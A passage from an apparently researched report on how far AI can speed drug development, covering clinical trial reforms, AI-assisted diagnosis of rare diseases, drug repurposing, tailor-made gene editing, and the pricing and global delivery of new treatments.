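AI can already help draft applications, choose hospitals and find suitable patients in medical records. Teslo expects this to help only "at the margins" unless regulation changes, but it may help more with recruitment, which takes more than a year in a typical trial. In the hip-fracture trial, a central team coordinated the Dutch hospitals, which each enrolled about one patient a month, compared with 0.31 for American hospitals and 0.14 for Canadian ones. The countries may have differed in other ways, but better organisation probably explains some of the gap, and AI could do part of that organising.

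So far, AI hasn't made trials faster overall. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that success rates rose in 2025 among AI-driven programmes, while trials in general took longer and the gaps between them grew by three months. Part of the slowdown came from a larger share of cancer trials, which recruit patients slowly, even though they recruited faster than before.

### The FDA's larger reforms

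In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the head of the FDA, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that the agency would normally require one pivotal trial (one large and rigorous enough to support approval) instead of two. The FDA still expects companies to add other supporting evidence, such as results in related diseases or animals, according to BioSpace's *It's Official*. The change is smaller than it sounds because two trials have not been a legal requirement since 1997, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, and one has been the most common number of studies behind an approval since 2017, according to Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026). In *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), BioCentury doubts that the policy will bring the surge in drug development that Makary predicted.

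It will also save more money than time, because companies often run their two pivotal trials side by side. But it will raise the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work. Such a drug has about a one in 40 chance of passing a single trial by luck, but only one in 1,600 of passing two.

The risk of approving a useless drug after a single trial depends on what share of the drugs tested work. If half of 100 drugs work, and each of those has a 90% chance of passing, a single trial of each lets through 45 good drugs and about one useless one. If only ten work, nine good drugs and about two useless ones pass. AI could therefore make it safer to rely on a single trial by improving the candidates that reach it, but this wouldn't help detect side effects too rare to show up in one trial.

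Faster reviews can shorten drug development only slightly. Even if the whole regulatory process took no time, the average time to test and approve a drug would fall only from 10.5 years, the figure for 2011 to 2020, to 9.2. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher for drugs it considers national priorities and promised a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. Companies still value a faster review because they can sell the drug for longer before the patent ends. An older kind of voucher, which cuts four to six months from a review, routinely sells for more than $100 million.

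The most ambitious plan would replace separate trial phases with continuous trials. In September 2026 the US health department launched SURPASS, which will fund teams for five years to run such trials, analyse the results as they come in and use computer simulations to reduce the number of patients needed. Its manager sees no reason why it can't halve development times and cut costs to a tenth, according to *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026). *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the department is considering ending the phased system altogether.

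Continuous trials would remove the gaps between phases, which totalled 25 months for rentosertib, and patients from the early stages could count towards the final result. This could plausibly halve the total time for diseases with quick outcomes. But an osteoporosis trial would still need two years for bone density to change, and a trial in early prostate cancer could finish in less than a decade only if it used a surrogate measure that doctors trust.

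## Rare diseases: diagnosis, reused drugs and treatments for one patient

Most of the trials described so far needed hundreds or thousands of patients, and many diseases don't have that many. Under American law, a disease is rare if fewer than 200,000 people in the country have it. Alan Beggs, who directs a rare-disease research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, refers to about 8,000 such diseases in OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). Together they affect one American in ten, or more than 30 million people, half of them children, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). That is an average of under 4,000 Americans per disease, though some have only a handful of known patients.

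Nearly 95% of patients with rare diseases lack an approved treatment, according to the FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026). MichBio, an industry association in Michigan, reports in *FDA's Rare Disease Framework* that about 5% of rare diseases had an approved treatment in 2025. The two figures are unlikely to both be right, because companies tend to choose diseases with more patients. The treated 5% of diseases should therefore cover more than 5% of patients, so the true share of patients without a treatment is probably below 95%.

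The FDA approved 28 new drugs for rare diseases in the past year. At that rate, even if each drug were the first for its disease, it would take about 270 years to cover the roughly 7,600 rare diseases that still have no treatment.

Rare diseases as a group affect many people's lives, although a cure for a disease with 500 patients would affect few. If one person in ten had a rare disease and cases were spread at random, 65% of families of ten would include a patient. The real share is lower because many of these diseases are genetic and cluster in families. But a child's illness also changes the lives of parents who give up work to care for the child. Most families would gain more from a method that works for hundreds of diseases than from any single cure.

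### Why small numbers deter developers

A company has to pay for research, trials and a way of making a drug before it can sell any. To recover this fixed cost, each treatment has to bring in a share of it on top of what the treatment costs to make. In Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report*, the doctor David Fajgenbaum puts the cost of a new drug at $1 billion, which comes to $2,000 per patient if 500,000 people eventually take it and $2 million if only 500 do.

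| Number of patients (N) | New drug, F = $1 billion | New drug if AI cut F by two-thirds | Old drug tested in a new disease, F = $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50 million each | $17 million each | $250,000 each |
| 500 | $2 million each | $667,000 each | $10,000 each |
| 500,000 | $2,000 each | $667 each | $10 each |

The last two columns use illustrative costs. Trials for rare diseases are usually smaller, so F is often below $1 billion, but it doesn't shrink in proportion to N. A drug for 500 people needs much the same laboratory work and animal safety tests as a drug for 500,000. Even if AI cut development costs by two-thirds, companies would still need to charge very high prices, and some already charge millions of dollars. Since 1983, American law has offered makers of rare-disease drugs tax credits and seven years of protection from competitors. These incentives help when a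 drug has 500 patients, but much less when it has 20.

Having few patients also limits what a trial can prove. If a disease has 500 patients, the previous section's example trial of a very effective drug would need about 8% of them, and its example trial of a weak drug would need more than five times as many people as have the disease.

### Finding the name of a disease

The quickest way AI can help patients with rare diseases is by diagnosing them, which requires no new drug or trial. Spichak reports in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (2026) that a diagnosis now takes almost five years on average. The hard part is now interpreting a patient's DNA rather than reading it. Beggs explains in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that one genome produces a table of about 500,000 genetic differences. Removing the common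 ones still leaves up to 10,000 in 500 to 1,000 genes, and a specialist has to work out which of them, if any, explains the symptoms.

About half of patients have no genetic diagnosis even after extensive testing. Reanalyzing old test results can lead to a diagnosis because researchers keep linking more genes to diseases, but specialists rarely have time to do this.

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI tried this on 376 unsolved cases. They used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the literature and reasons about what it finds. For each patient, they gave it a coded list of symptoms and a filtered table of genetic differences, usually from the child and both parents. The model took six to ten minutes per case to propose explanations and set out the evidence for each. The researchers had first tested it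 on cases they had already solved. It found the right gene and variant in two separate runs for 48 of 51 mixed cases, and the right diagnosis for 45 of 57 patients with nerve and muscle diseases.

A suggestion counted as a diagnosis only after four steps. At least two researchers reviewed the evidence, and experts classified the variant as disease-causing or probably disease-causing under the rules that clinical laboratories use. A certified laboratory then confirmed it, and the patient's doctors gave the result to the family.

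Eighteen patients, or 4.8%, received a diagnosis in this way. The rate was 10% for children with developmental conditions of the brain but only 1% for sudden unexplained deaths, where a single faulty gene is less often the cause. Someone else had already diagnosed seven of the 18, but the researchers' records didn't include those diagnoses, so only 11, or 2.9% of all patients, were new. The seven are still evidence that the method finds correct answers. ABC News mentions the 18 patients but not the other 358, which makes the model look far more reliable than it was.

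In one case the model proposed that a child was missing a piece of chromosome 22, although the table didn't list this deletion. It based this on a run of poor-quality readings on that chromosome, together with the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

The researchers did not measure how much work false leads caused. Beggs says the model usually names two to six possibilities per case, which would mean roughly 40 to 125 suggestions for each confirmed diagnosis. Experts could presumably dismiss many of them quickly, but not always safely. Spichak describes research by Aranzazu Viñas suggesting that doctors keep trusting an AI system's judgment even after new clinical information shows it is wrong. The model dates from 2025, and nobody has reported how much better the newest models do on the same cases.

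Beggs says that only a small subset of patients get a specific therapy as a result of their diagnosis. If 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment, we would expect about one of the 18 patients to get one. Kyra, another of the 18, began to lose strength when she was nine, and by 13 she used a wheelchair and depended on a ventilator. About a week before she turned 28, she learned that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy. "At the very least it's nice to have a name," she told ABC News. The disease has no cure.

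Patients can gain in other ways. Stav Rones, a software engineer who searched for years for the cause of his muscle problems, says the diagnosis helped him plan for children. Beggs adds that it put Rones in touch with a company developing a drug for his condition. In Canada, software called ThinkRare searched the records of the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario and identified a boy named Antony as someone who should see a specialist. He later got help at school that his family couldn't get before. According to Spichak, ThinkRare has led to 21 diagnoses with a success rate of 70%, which implies that doctors tested about 30 children. Software like this could save more time than reopening old cases, because it can find patients near the start of the five-year wait.

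Better diagnosis also makes new drugs more attractive to develop. If half the people with a disease don't know they have it, diagnosing them all would double N and halve F/N. It would also double the number of people a trial could recruit.

### New uses for old drugs

Drug repurposing (using an approved drug against a disease it was not approved for) takes longer than a diagnosis but much less time than developing a new drug. Doctors already know the drug's common side effects, factories already make it, and American doctors can legally prescribe it for other diseases without waiting for the FDA to approve the new use.

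This approach saved Fajgenbaum's life. As a medical student he fell ill with Castleman disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's organs, and nearly died five times. He studied his own blood and found signs that a protein called mTOR was overactive. He started taking sirolimus, a drug for kidney-transplant patients that blocks mTOR, and has been in remission for more than 11 years since. In 2022 he co-founded Every Cure, a non-profit that uses AI to look for existing drugs that could treat other diseases.

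Every Cure says it considers 75 million combinations of about 4,000 approved drugs and 18,000 diseases. Its software searches data on diseases, drugs, genes and proteins for connections that people have missed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly-based Every Cure gets $76M in funding from ARPA-H*. If a disease makes a protein overactive and a drug for another condition blocks that protein, the pair should rank highly. The software can score every pair in less than a day.

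The medical team reviews more than 1,000 of the software's suggestions a month and feeds its judgments back to improve the ranking. At that speed, reviewing all 75 million pairs would take about 6,000 years, so which ones get reviewed depends on the ranking. By the end of 2025 the team had assessed about 8,000 pairs. Of these, 99 went to a medical review and 16 to a deeper one. A panel of outside scientists endorsed 11, and nine became active programmes. Some of the nine need laboratory work and others need trials. A few already have good evidence, so Every Cure mainly has to tell doctors about them.

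No trial has yet shown that the ranking finds treatments that work. Every Cure's annual report describes three patients who recovered on reused drugs, but it credits Fajgenbaum and his university laboratory, not the software. For example, he found a little-noticed 2013 paper that pointed to a drug for his uncle's cancer, and his uncle is still cancer-free nine years later. These cases are good evidence that overlooked treatments exist, and AI is good at reading neglected papers. But they don't show how often the software's top suggestions are right. Some of the nine programmes also began with people rather than the software. In 2021, before Every Cure existed, doctors published a case of a child treated with the drug DFMO for Bachmann-Bupp syndrome.

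An AI search helped doctors find a drug for Jorie Kraus, a toddler in Minnesota with DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome, which slows development and has only about 300 known patients. Delayed Gratification's *A new hope* reports that two doctors at the Mayo Clinic had an AI system search thousands of drugs for ones that might raise the level of the protein she lacks. It proposed seven, and they chose clonazepam, a cheap epilepsy drug in use since the 1970s. Jorie, who had kept toppling over, soon began to walk, and within days she was babbling.

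The sudden change is encouraging, but one child's progress can't prove that a drug works, because toddlers start to walk and babble as they grow. For a symptom that comes and goes, such as seizures, doctors can get a clearer answer from a single patient by comparing pairs of periods, one on the drug and one on a placebo, in random order. If the drug had no effect, the chance that the patient would do better on it in all five of five pairs would be one in 32. This doesn't work for walking, because a child who has learned to walk won't forget how during the placebo weeks, so researchers need a group of patients. In February 2026 Cures Within Reach (2026), a charity that funds trials of existing drugs, chose to pay for a trial of a seizure drug for Jorie's syndrome, due to start that year at the Mayo Clinic. It is also funding trials of AI predictions in two other rare conditions.

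Charities and governments have to pay for such trials because companies seldom will. Every Cure says that 80% of approved drugs are off-patent and unprofitable. If a company spent $5 million to show that a ten-cent generic pill helps 500 patients, it would have to earn $10,000 from each patient to break even. But once the result is public, pharmacists can fill the prescription with any maker's ten-cent version, so other makers benefit from the trial without having paid for it. A company can sometimes patent the new use, but it is hard to stop pharmacists from dispensing the generic.

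The American government's health research agency, ARPA-H, will give Every Cure up to $76 million over three years for at least 20 laboratory studies and 10 trials, according to Global Genes' *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026). That averages about $2.5 million each, so $5 million is a reasonable guess for one laboratory study and one trial. The results of these studies and trials will be the first real test of the ranking.

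### Baby KJ

Many patients have a genetic fault that no existing drug can correct. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated one of them, a baby named KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy they had made only for him. KJ was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, which affects about one baby in 1.3 million. His liver lacked a working enzyme that helps clear ammonia from the blood, and ammonia damages the brain. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. Those who survive need a strict low-protein diet and usually a liver transplant.

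Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and their colleagues described the treatment in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2025. It took about six months to develop:

1. Sequencing showed that one wrong DNA letter in one copy of the gene made KJ's cells stop building the enzyme too early.
2. The team chose a base editor, a molecule that changes a single DNA letter, and a guide RNA to steer it to the right place. They tested different combinations in cells carrying KJ's mutation.
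3. They tested the treatment in mice and monkeys, and looked in human cells for edits in the wrong places.
4. Companies made the editor's genetic instructions and packed them into tiny fat particles, like those in the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. In the bloodstream, such particles collect mainly in the liver.
5. The FDA gave permission within a week of the application. KJ received a low first dose in February 2025 and larger ones in March and April.

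After the treatment, KJ could eat more protein and needed half as much of one of his ammonia-lowering drugs. He went home in June 2025. Doctors don't know how many of his liver cells the treatment corrected, because sampling his liver would have been too risky. They will have to follow him for years to learn how long the benefit lasts.

AI seems to have contributed little. The treatment combined DNA sequencing, base editing and particles that earlier researchers had developed over many years. It was ready quickly in large part because the team had already worked on similar treatments, the companies donated part of the work, and the FDA moved quickly. AI might help the next team choose a guide RNA or predict unwanted edits, but it would save weeks or months from a process that already took only half a year.

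KJ got his treatment faster than most patients get a diagnosis, but for everyone else, tailor-made treatment is still the slowest of the three routes because most of the work has to start again for the next mutation. Musunuru said the cost was close to that of a liver transplant, which is $800,000 or more. He and Ahrens-Nicklas now plan a trial that would give children with related diseases versions of the same treatment. Companies are also interested. One called Aurora hopes to build on the FDA's new rules for tailor-made therapies, according to BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*.

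### The FDA's new rules

The F/N problem is at its worst when N is one, and the obvious way around it is to share costs between patients with different mutations. Suppose a company spends P on work that every version of a treatment can use, such as the editor and the particles, and V on work specific to each version. With K versions and n patients for each, the cost per patient is

P/(Kn) + V/n

If P is $200 million, V is $2 million and each version treats five patients (n = 5), a single version costs about $40 million per patient. With a hundred versions, the cost falls to $800,000 per patient. Half of that is V/n, which stays the same however many versions are added.

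In October 2026 the FDA proposed rules, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, that would make this kind of sharing much easier for diseases caused by known mutations in a single gene. According to MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a developer would define in advance which parts of the treatment may vary, such as the guide RNA. The FDA would then treat a new version within those limits as a manufacturing change instead of a new product, and the developer might not need another trial. Developers would still have to check every combination of guide and editor for unwanted edits, so V would not disappear. Another draft, from June, would let them reuse existing safety and manufacturing data. FDA officials say this would reduce redundant testing, which should also lower V.

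These proposals build on the "plausible mechanism" framework of February 2026, which concerns the evidence needed for approval when a disease has too few patients for a randomised trial. The FDA lists five criteria. The developer must:

- identify the abnormality that causes the disease;
- show that the treatment acts on that cause or something close to it;
- have good records of what happens to untreated patients;
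- confirm that the treatment hit or edited its target;
- for full approval, show that patients improved, or that a marker known to predict improvement did.

KJ's case would meet the first two easily. The fourth would be harder to meet without a liver sample, though his higher protein tolerance is indirect evidence.

The Rare Disease Framework, which the FDA (2026) announced on 14 October, is broader and less definite. It is meant to cover all rare diseases and to bring clearer expectations about evidence, earlier advice from patients and more use of outside experts. Another aim is to make the FDA more consistent. MichBio cites two lawyers who say that the agency already allows flexibility but applies it unevenly, so a company can't be sure that evidence accepted at the start will still be enough at the end. That uncertainty discourages investment even when the rules are generous. The framework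 has not yet created a new route to approval, and the public can comment on it until 11 December.

### The risk of weaker evidence

The main worry about these rules is that the FDA will approve treatments that don't work or aren't safe. This is less of a worry when the disease follows a predictable course without treatment. In 2017 Jerry Mendell and colleagues reported on 15 babies who had received a gene therapy for the most severe common form of spinal muscular atrophy. All were alive at 20 months without permanent help to breathe, compared with 8% of untreated babies in earlier records, so a placebo group wasn't needed to show that the treatment worked.

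Most diseases are less predictable. Suppose records suggest that 30% of untreated patients stay stable for a year, and all five patients in a trial do so. If the treatment had no effect, the chance of that would be about one in 400. But the records may come mostly from the sickest patients, since they visit hospitals most often. If the true figure is 60%, the chance is about one in 13, and the trial is much less convincing. A trial of five patients also provides little evidence about safety. If none of them has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 45%.

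A plausible mechanism can also be misleading. In 2023 the FDA approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne, because it made patients' muscles produce a shortened version of the protein they lack. A placebo-controlled trial then missed its main goal, but in 2024 a senior official overruled the agency's reviewers and extended the approval to most patients. Two teenagers died of liver failure after treatment in 2025, and the FDA restricted the approval again.

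Correcting the mutation is more promising than raising a substitute protein, though it may come too late for a child whose brain is already damaged. Requiring large trials would leave a disease with ten patients without a treatment. A sensible compromise would be to approve such treatments on limited evidence and follow every patient for years, which is feasible when there are so few. But a lawyer quoted by BioSpace says the draft leaves open what companies must do after approval, among other questions.

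### Whose disease gets attention

When companies and governments don't pay for research on a disease, families often do. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Three Critical Lessons About Ultra-Rare Disease Treatment in 2026*, warns that success increasingly depends on parents' wealth rather than medical need. Few parents could do what Matt Wilsey did, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur whose daughter has NGLY1 deficiency. He set up a foundation and then a company, which has taken a gene therapy into human trials.

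Knowledge and connections matter as well as money. Fajgenbaum had medical training and a laboratory. The uncle he helped had a doctor in the family, and another patient's girlfriend had met Fajgenbaum at a conference. One of the trials Cures Within Reach is funding involves Jeremy Tanner, a neurologist whose daughter has the disease.

AI could make these advantages matter less. Jorie's mother, who has no medical training, used ChatGPT to learn about research on her daughter's condition. A search across all diseases also doesn't require anyone to know the right doctor. But these tools need good data, and Alexandre White-Brown, who manages ThinkRare, acknowledges that medical records are often worse for rural patients and those who are not white, so the software may miss some of the children who most need it. Research grants and donated work covered much of the cost of KJ's treatment, so his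 parents didn't have to be rich, but he was lucky to be born near one of the few teams in the world that could make the treatment.

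## Who gets a new treatment: price, payment and delivery

KJ's parents did not have to buy his treatment, but most patients can get a new drug only if someone agrees to pay for it and a clinic within reach can give it to them. Amodei expects payment and delivery to go fairly well, because medicines "generally are successfully deployed and used" once they exist. He thinks people adopt most health technologies when they can choose for themselves, whereas collective political decisions have held back technologies such as nuclear power.

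He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He draws on the example of smallpox, which a global campaign wiped out in the 1970s, and thinks AI could plan such campaigns better than people do. Some inventions would also be easier to distribute, such as a malaria vaccine that works after one dose instead of a drug people need every time they fall ill. He adds that this would take a huge effort by charities and governments, so the forecast is partly a goal.

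Delivering half of the benefits could mean reaching far fewer than half of the patients. If one childhood vaccine prevented most of the deaths, delivering it widely might count as half the benefit even if few sick adults got any treatment. But for a single drug, the natural test is how many of the patients get it, and several recent drugs have been on sale long enough to check. AI discovered none of the treatments in this section, but an AI-designed drug would go through the same stages after approval.

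### What a patent pays for

While a patent keeps copies of a drug off the market, the manufacturer can charge far more than the drug costs to make. The extra money pays for research, including on drugs that failed. But the high price keeps some patients waiting until the patent ends and other companies can sell generic copies.

Suppose a drug costs $20 a year to make and would help a million people. Under a patent, the company charges $1,000 a year and 400,000 people get it. The company earns $392 million a year towards its research, but 600,000 people go without, including many who could have paid $20. If the patent has ten years left, they miss a total of 6 million years of treatment. Without a patent, rivals would sell the drug for about $20 from the start. The company would never recover its research costs, and might not have developed the drug.

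Each extra year of patent protection gives companies more reason to invent, but also adds a year of high prices for drugs they would have invented anyway. The economist William Nordhaus analysed this trade-off in 1969. If AI made drugs much cheaper to develop, shorter patents could support the same amount of research. Most countries couldn't make that change alone, because world trade rules require patents to last at least 20 years.

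Once a drug exists, its maker has already spent the research money and charges what buyers will pay, so cheaper research would not lower prices by itself. Competition lowers prices. The American company Gilead gave US buyers an average discount of 22% on its hepatitis C drugs in 2014. A rival's drug arrived that December, and the average discount rose to 46% the next year. AI could increase competition by making it quicker to design a second or third drug for the same target, as Nimbus did with its psoriasis pill.

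### Between approval and a treated child

Children with Sanfilippo syndrome type A lack a working enzyme, so a substance it would normally break down builds up in the brain. They lose speech and other abilities and live for about 15 years on average. Fayuvi, a gene therapy from the American company Ultragenyx, uses a virus to carry a working copy of the gene into their cells in a single infusion. The FDA approved it in September 2026 as the first treatment for the disease, a year after turning it down and asking for more manufacturing data, according to pharmaphorum's *Ultragenyx gets FDA nod for first Sanfilippo A gene therapy* (2026). Its list price is $3.95 million, according to Adamou's *Ultragenyx sets $3.95m list price for fatal rare disease therapy* (2026).

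A child can get Fayuvi only if a doctor recognises the disease early enough. The trial behind the approval enrolled children aged two to five. Since a rare-disease diagnosis takes almost five years on average, a child whose symptoms start at three could be eight before being diagnosed. The family then has to find a hospital that can give the infusion, and doctors usually have to check that the child's immune system won't attack the virus used in the treatment. Ultragenyx said it hoped to start supplying treatment centres within 30 to 60 days of approval.

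An insurer also has to agree to pay. Ultragenyx defends the price by saying that lifetime care for one of these children can cost as much as $8 million. Spread over 15 years, that is about $530,000 a year. An insurer that paid $3.95 million for the treatment and covered the child for four years, until a parent changed jobs, would save at most $2.1 million. Any later savings would go to the next insurer. A national health service keeps its patients for life, so it has more reason to pay, although a treated child who lives longer may also need care for longer.

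pharmaphorum cites the company's estimate that 3,000 to 5,000 people in the developed world have the disease. Treating them all at the list price would cost $12 billion to $20 billion, though many are probably too old to gain much. The estimate leaves out children in poorer countries, where hardly any family or health service could pay such a price.

### HIV drugs in Africa

Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of three drugs in late 1996. The treatment cost about $10,000 a year. UN agencies, academics and major donors argued that poor countries should concentrate on prevention instead, according to *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011). Patients' groups protested from New York to Bangkok. When 39 drug companies went to court over a South African law that would allow cheaper imports, the government arguably won. Brazil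 guaranteed free treatment and made some of the drugs itself. It also issued a compulsory licence, which allows another supplier to provide a drug without the patent owner's consent, according to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* (Nunn, Fonseca and colleagues, 2007).

In early 2001 an Indian manufacturer announced that it could make the three-drug HIV treatment for less than a dollar a day. By September, the price of the brand-name version of the most common combination had fallen from $10,439 to $727 a year, according to *HIV Treatment as Prevention*. But *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest*, written soon afterwards, cites an estimate that only 300,000 of the 6 million people who could have benefited were getting the drugs.

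HIV treatment spread after donors funded it and it became simpler to deliver. From 2003, much of the money came from PEPFAR, an American government programme, and the Global Fund, which pools donors' money to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Malawi had one-hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States, so nurses took over most of the care. Manufacturers combined the three drugs in one pill, and the World Health Organization advised clinics not to make laboratory tests a condition of treatment. By late 2007, about 3 million people worldwide were on treatment, according to *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices*.

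At the end of 2011 more than 8 million people were on treatment, or 54% of those eligible, according to *Antiretrovirals for low income countries*. That was 15 years after rich countries began using the drugs and more than ten after the Indian offer. *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries* reports that in 2013 WHO advised doctors to start treatment earlier, which raised the number eligible to 25.9 million. By that standard, the 9.7 million people treated in 2012 were 37% of those eligible. Now 32.1 million people are on treatment, 29 million of them in developing countries, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). That total is a little under 80% of everyone with HIV.

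### Hepatitis C, sickle-cell disease and obesity

Gilead's sofosbuvir, which the FDA approved in December 2013, cures more than 90% of people with hepatitis C when taken with other drugs. A 12-week course cost $84,000 in the United States. In 2014, Gilead licensed Indian companies to make generics for about 90 poorer countries. But WHO estimates that only 20% of people with the disease had received a cure by the end of 2022. Most of the rest didn't know they were infected.

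Egypt, where about one person in ten had hepatitis C, did far better than the United States. Local companies could copy the drug because Egypt had not granted the main patent, and they brought the price of a course below $100. In 2018 and 2019 the government tested nearly 50 million people in seven months and treated those infected for free. By 2023, according to WHO, Egypt had diagnosed 87% of people with the virus and treated 93% of those, or about 81% of the total. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that only about a third of people with a record of infection had cleared the virus by 2022. Many American insurers had paid only for patients whose livers were already damaged, or who had stopped using drugs and alcohol.

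In December 2023, the FDA approved two gene therapies for sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain and shortens lives. Casgevy costs $2.2 million and Lyfgenia $3.1 million. A hospital collects the patient's blood stem cells, sometimes over several visits, and sends them to a factory, which can take months to alter them. Doctors then destroy the patient's remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy, which can cause infertility, and return the altered cells. The patient spends weeks in hospital.

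By the end of September 2025, 39 people worldwide had received Casgevy, a therapy for sickle-cell disease and a related disorder. Its maker, Vertex, had estimated that about 35,000 people with these conditions in the United States and Europe could benefit. Nearly 8 million people have sickle-cell disease, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could provide the therapy even if it were free.

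GLP-1 drugs, which copy a gut hormone that reduces appetite, spread fastest among people who could pay. The FDA approved Wegovy for weight loss in June 2021 at a list price of $1,349 a month. Demand exceeded the supply of injection pens, and the American shortage lasted until early 2025. By November 2025, 12% of American adults were taking a GLP-1 drug for weight, diabetes or another condition, according to the health-policy organisation KFF. About 137 million American adults qualify for one, so between a fifth and a quarter of those eligible were taking one. WHO expects that by 2030 the drugs will reach fewer than 10% of the people worldwide who could benefit.

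Manufacturing cost doesn't explain the high prices. Melissa Barber and colleagues estimated in 2024 that companies could make semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy, and sell it at a profit for less than $5 a month. Its patents expired in India and China in 2026, but US patent protection lasts into the 2030s.

### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection from Gilead that prevents nearly all HIV infections, shows that the first doses of a new drug can now reach poorer countries much faster. It costs about $28,000 a year in the United States. In October 2024, eight months before the FDA approved it for prevention, Gilead gave six manufacturers royalty-free licences to supply 120 poorer countries (Cullinan, *South Africa Grapples With The Promise And Price Of Injectable Lenacapavir*, 2026). Gilead's own doses reached Africa in November 2025, five months after approval. The Global Fund's *Prevention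 Breakthrough* (2026) describes it as the first HIV-prevention product to reach rich and poorer countries in the same year. The first generic doses arrived in Zambia in November 2026, a year after Gilead's first doses reached Africa (The Global Fund, *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*, 2026).

UNAIDS reports that 175,000 people in nine African countries had received it by October 2026. That is a small share of those at risk. In South Africa, which began its programme in June, fewer than 47,000 had started by late August. Actuaries advising the government say 1.7 million people a year would need it for five years to break the spread of HIV.

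South Africa's main problem is money. It has been asked to set aside $29.2 million of a three-year grant, or about $10 million a year, and to budget $60 per person. Generics should cost $40 per person, but supplying 1.7 million people would still cost $68 million a year. The United States is helping other countries buy the drug but refused to help South Africa because of political disagreements, Cullinan reports. The licences also exclude Brazil and Mexico, although people there took part in the trials.

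### Why some treatments spread faster

| Treatment | First approval or use | Price at launch | Lower price elsewhere or later | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV combination drugs | 1996 | About $10,000 a year | Almost $50 a year by 2011 | About 5% in the early 2000s and 54% in 2011, in poorer countries |
| Hepatitis C cures | December 2013 | $84,000 a course | Under $100 in Egypt | 20% worldwide by 2022, about 81% in Egypt by 2023 |
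| Sickle-cell gene therapies | December 2023 | $2.2 million and $3.1 million | None | Well under 1% by September 2025 |
| Wegovy and other GLP-1 drugs | June 2021 (Wegovy) | $1,349 a month | Generics in some countries from 2026 | 20% to 25% of eligible Americans by November 2025 |
| Lenacapavir for prevention | June 2025 | About $28,000 a year | $40 a year from 2027 | Under 3% of South Africa's yearly target by August 2026 |

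Americans and Egyptians with hepatitis C needed the same pills, but a far larger share of Egyptians got them, even though Egypt is poorer. Egypt had cheap generics, a government that wanted to eliminate the disease, and a campaign to find people who didn't know they had it. HIV drugs also show that a low price is not enough, since most of the fall in price came before most patients started treatment.

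Ease of delivery matters even more when a treatment needs a specialist hospital. A nurse can give a pill or an injection, but Casgevy requires a transplant, so generic licences would do little for sickle-cell patients in Nigeria until hospitals there could perform the transplants. For pills and injections, early licences can save years. After rich countries began using HIV drugs, African patients waited about five years for cheap versions, which came only after lawsuits and protests. Gilead granted generic licences for lenacapavir before the drug was approved, perhaps because both the company and its critics remembered that history.

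Amodei's first claim is true if "deployed" means that a drug goes on sale and many people use it. But the claim is much too optimistic about the share of patients who benefit. After nine years, a pill that nearly always cures hepatitis C had reached only a fifth of patients.

His second claim has some support. Egypt treated most of its hepatitis C patients within ten years of the drug's approval, and HIV treatment coverage passed 50% about ten years after the first cheap generics. But in both cases a drug was already available at the start of the period. Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI, so his five to ten years must also cover research and trials. With plenty of donor money, one or two vaccines or injections could perhaps be developed and delivered in that time. Delivering half of all AI's health benefits that quickly seems unlikely, especially as international HIV aid fell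 by 18% in 2025, according to UNAIDS.

### Paying for treatments in other ways

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product before companies have built the capacity to make it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, donors added $3.50 to the price of roughly the first fifth of the doses, which helped pay for factories.

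By 2020 the programme had vaccinated more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives, according to Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who helped develop the idea. Nobody knows how many of those children would have received the vaccine without the programme. Companies had nearly finished developing the vaccines by 2009, so the money paid for factories rather than research. The Gates Foundation made a similar promise in 2025, guaranteeing orders to one of lenacapavir's generic makers to help bring the price down to $40.

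Patent buyouts would go further. In a 1998 paper, Kremer proposed that a government auction a new patent to learn what companies think it is worth. The government would then pay the inventor that amount plus a premium and let anyone copy the invention. The premium reflects the fact that a drug is usually worth more to society than its maker can earn from it. To give companies a reason to bid honestly, the government would pick a few patents at random and sell them to the winning bidders. If bidders valued a drug at $2 billion, for example, a government might pay $3 billion, and patients could have generics at once. France did something similar in 1839, when it bought the rights to the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, and gave them to the public. The daguerreotype then spread quickly. No government has regularly bought out drug patents, however. One obstacle is the free-rider problem,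 since each country would rather another one paid.

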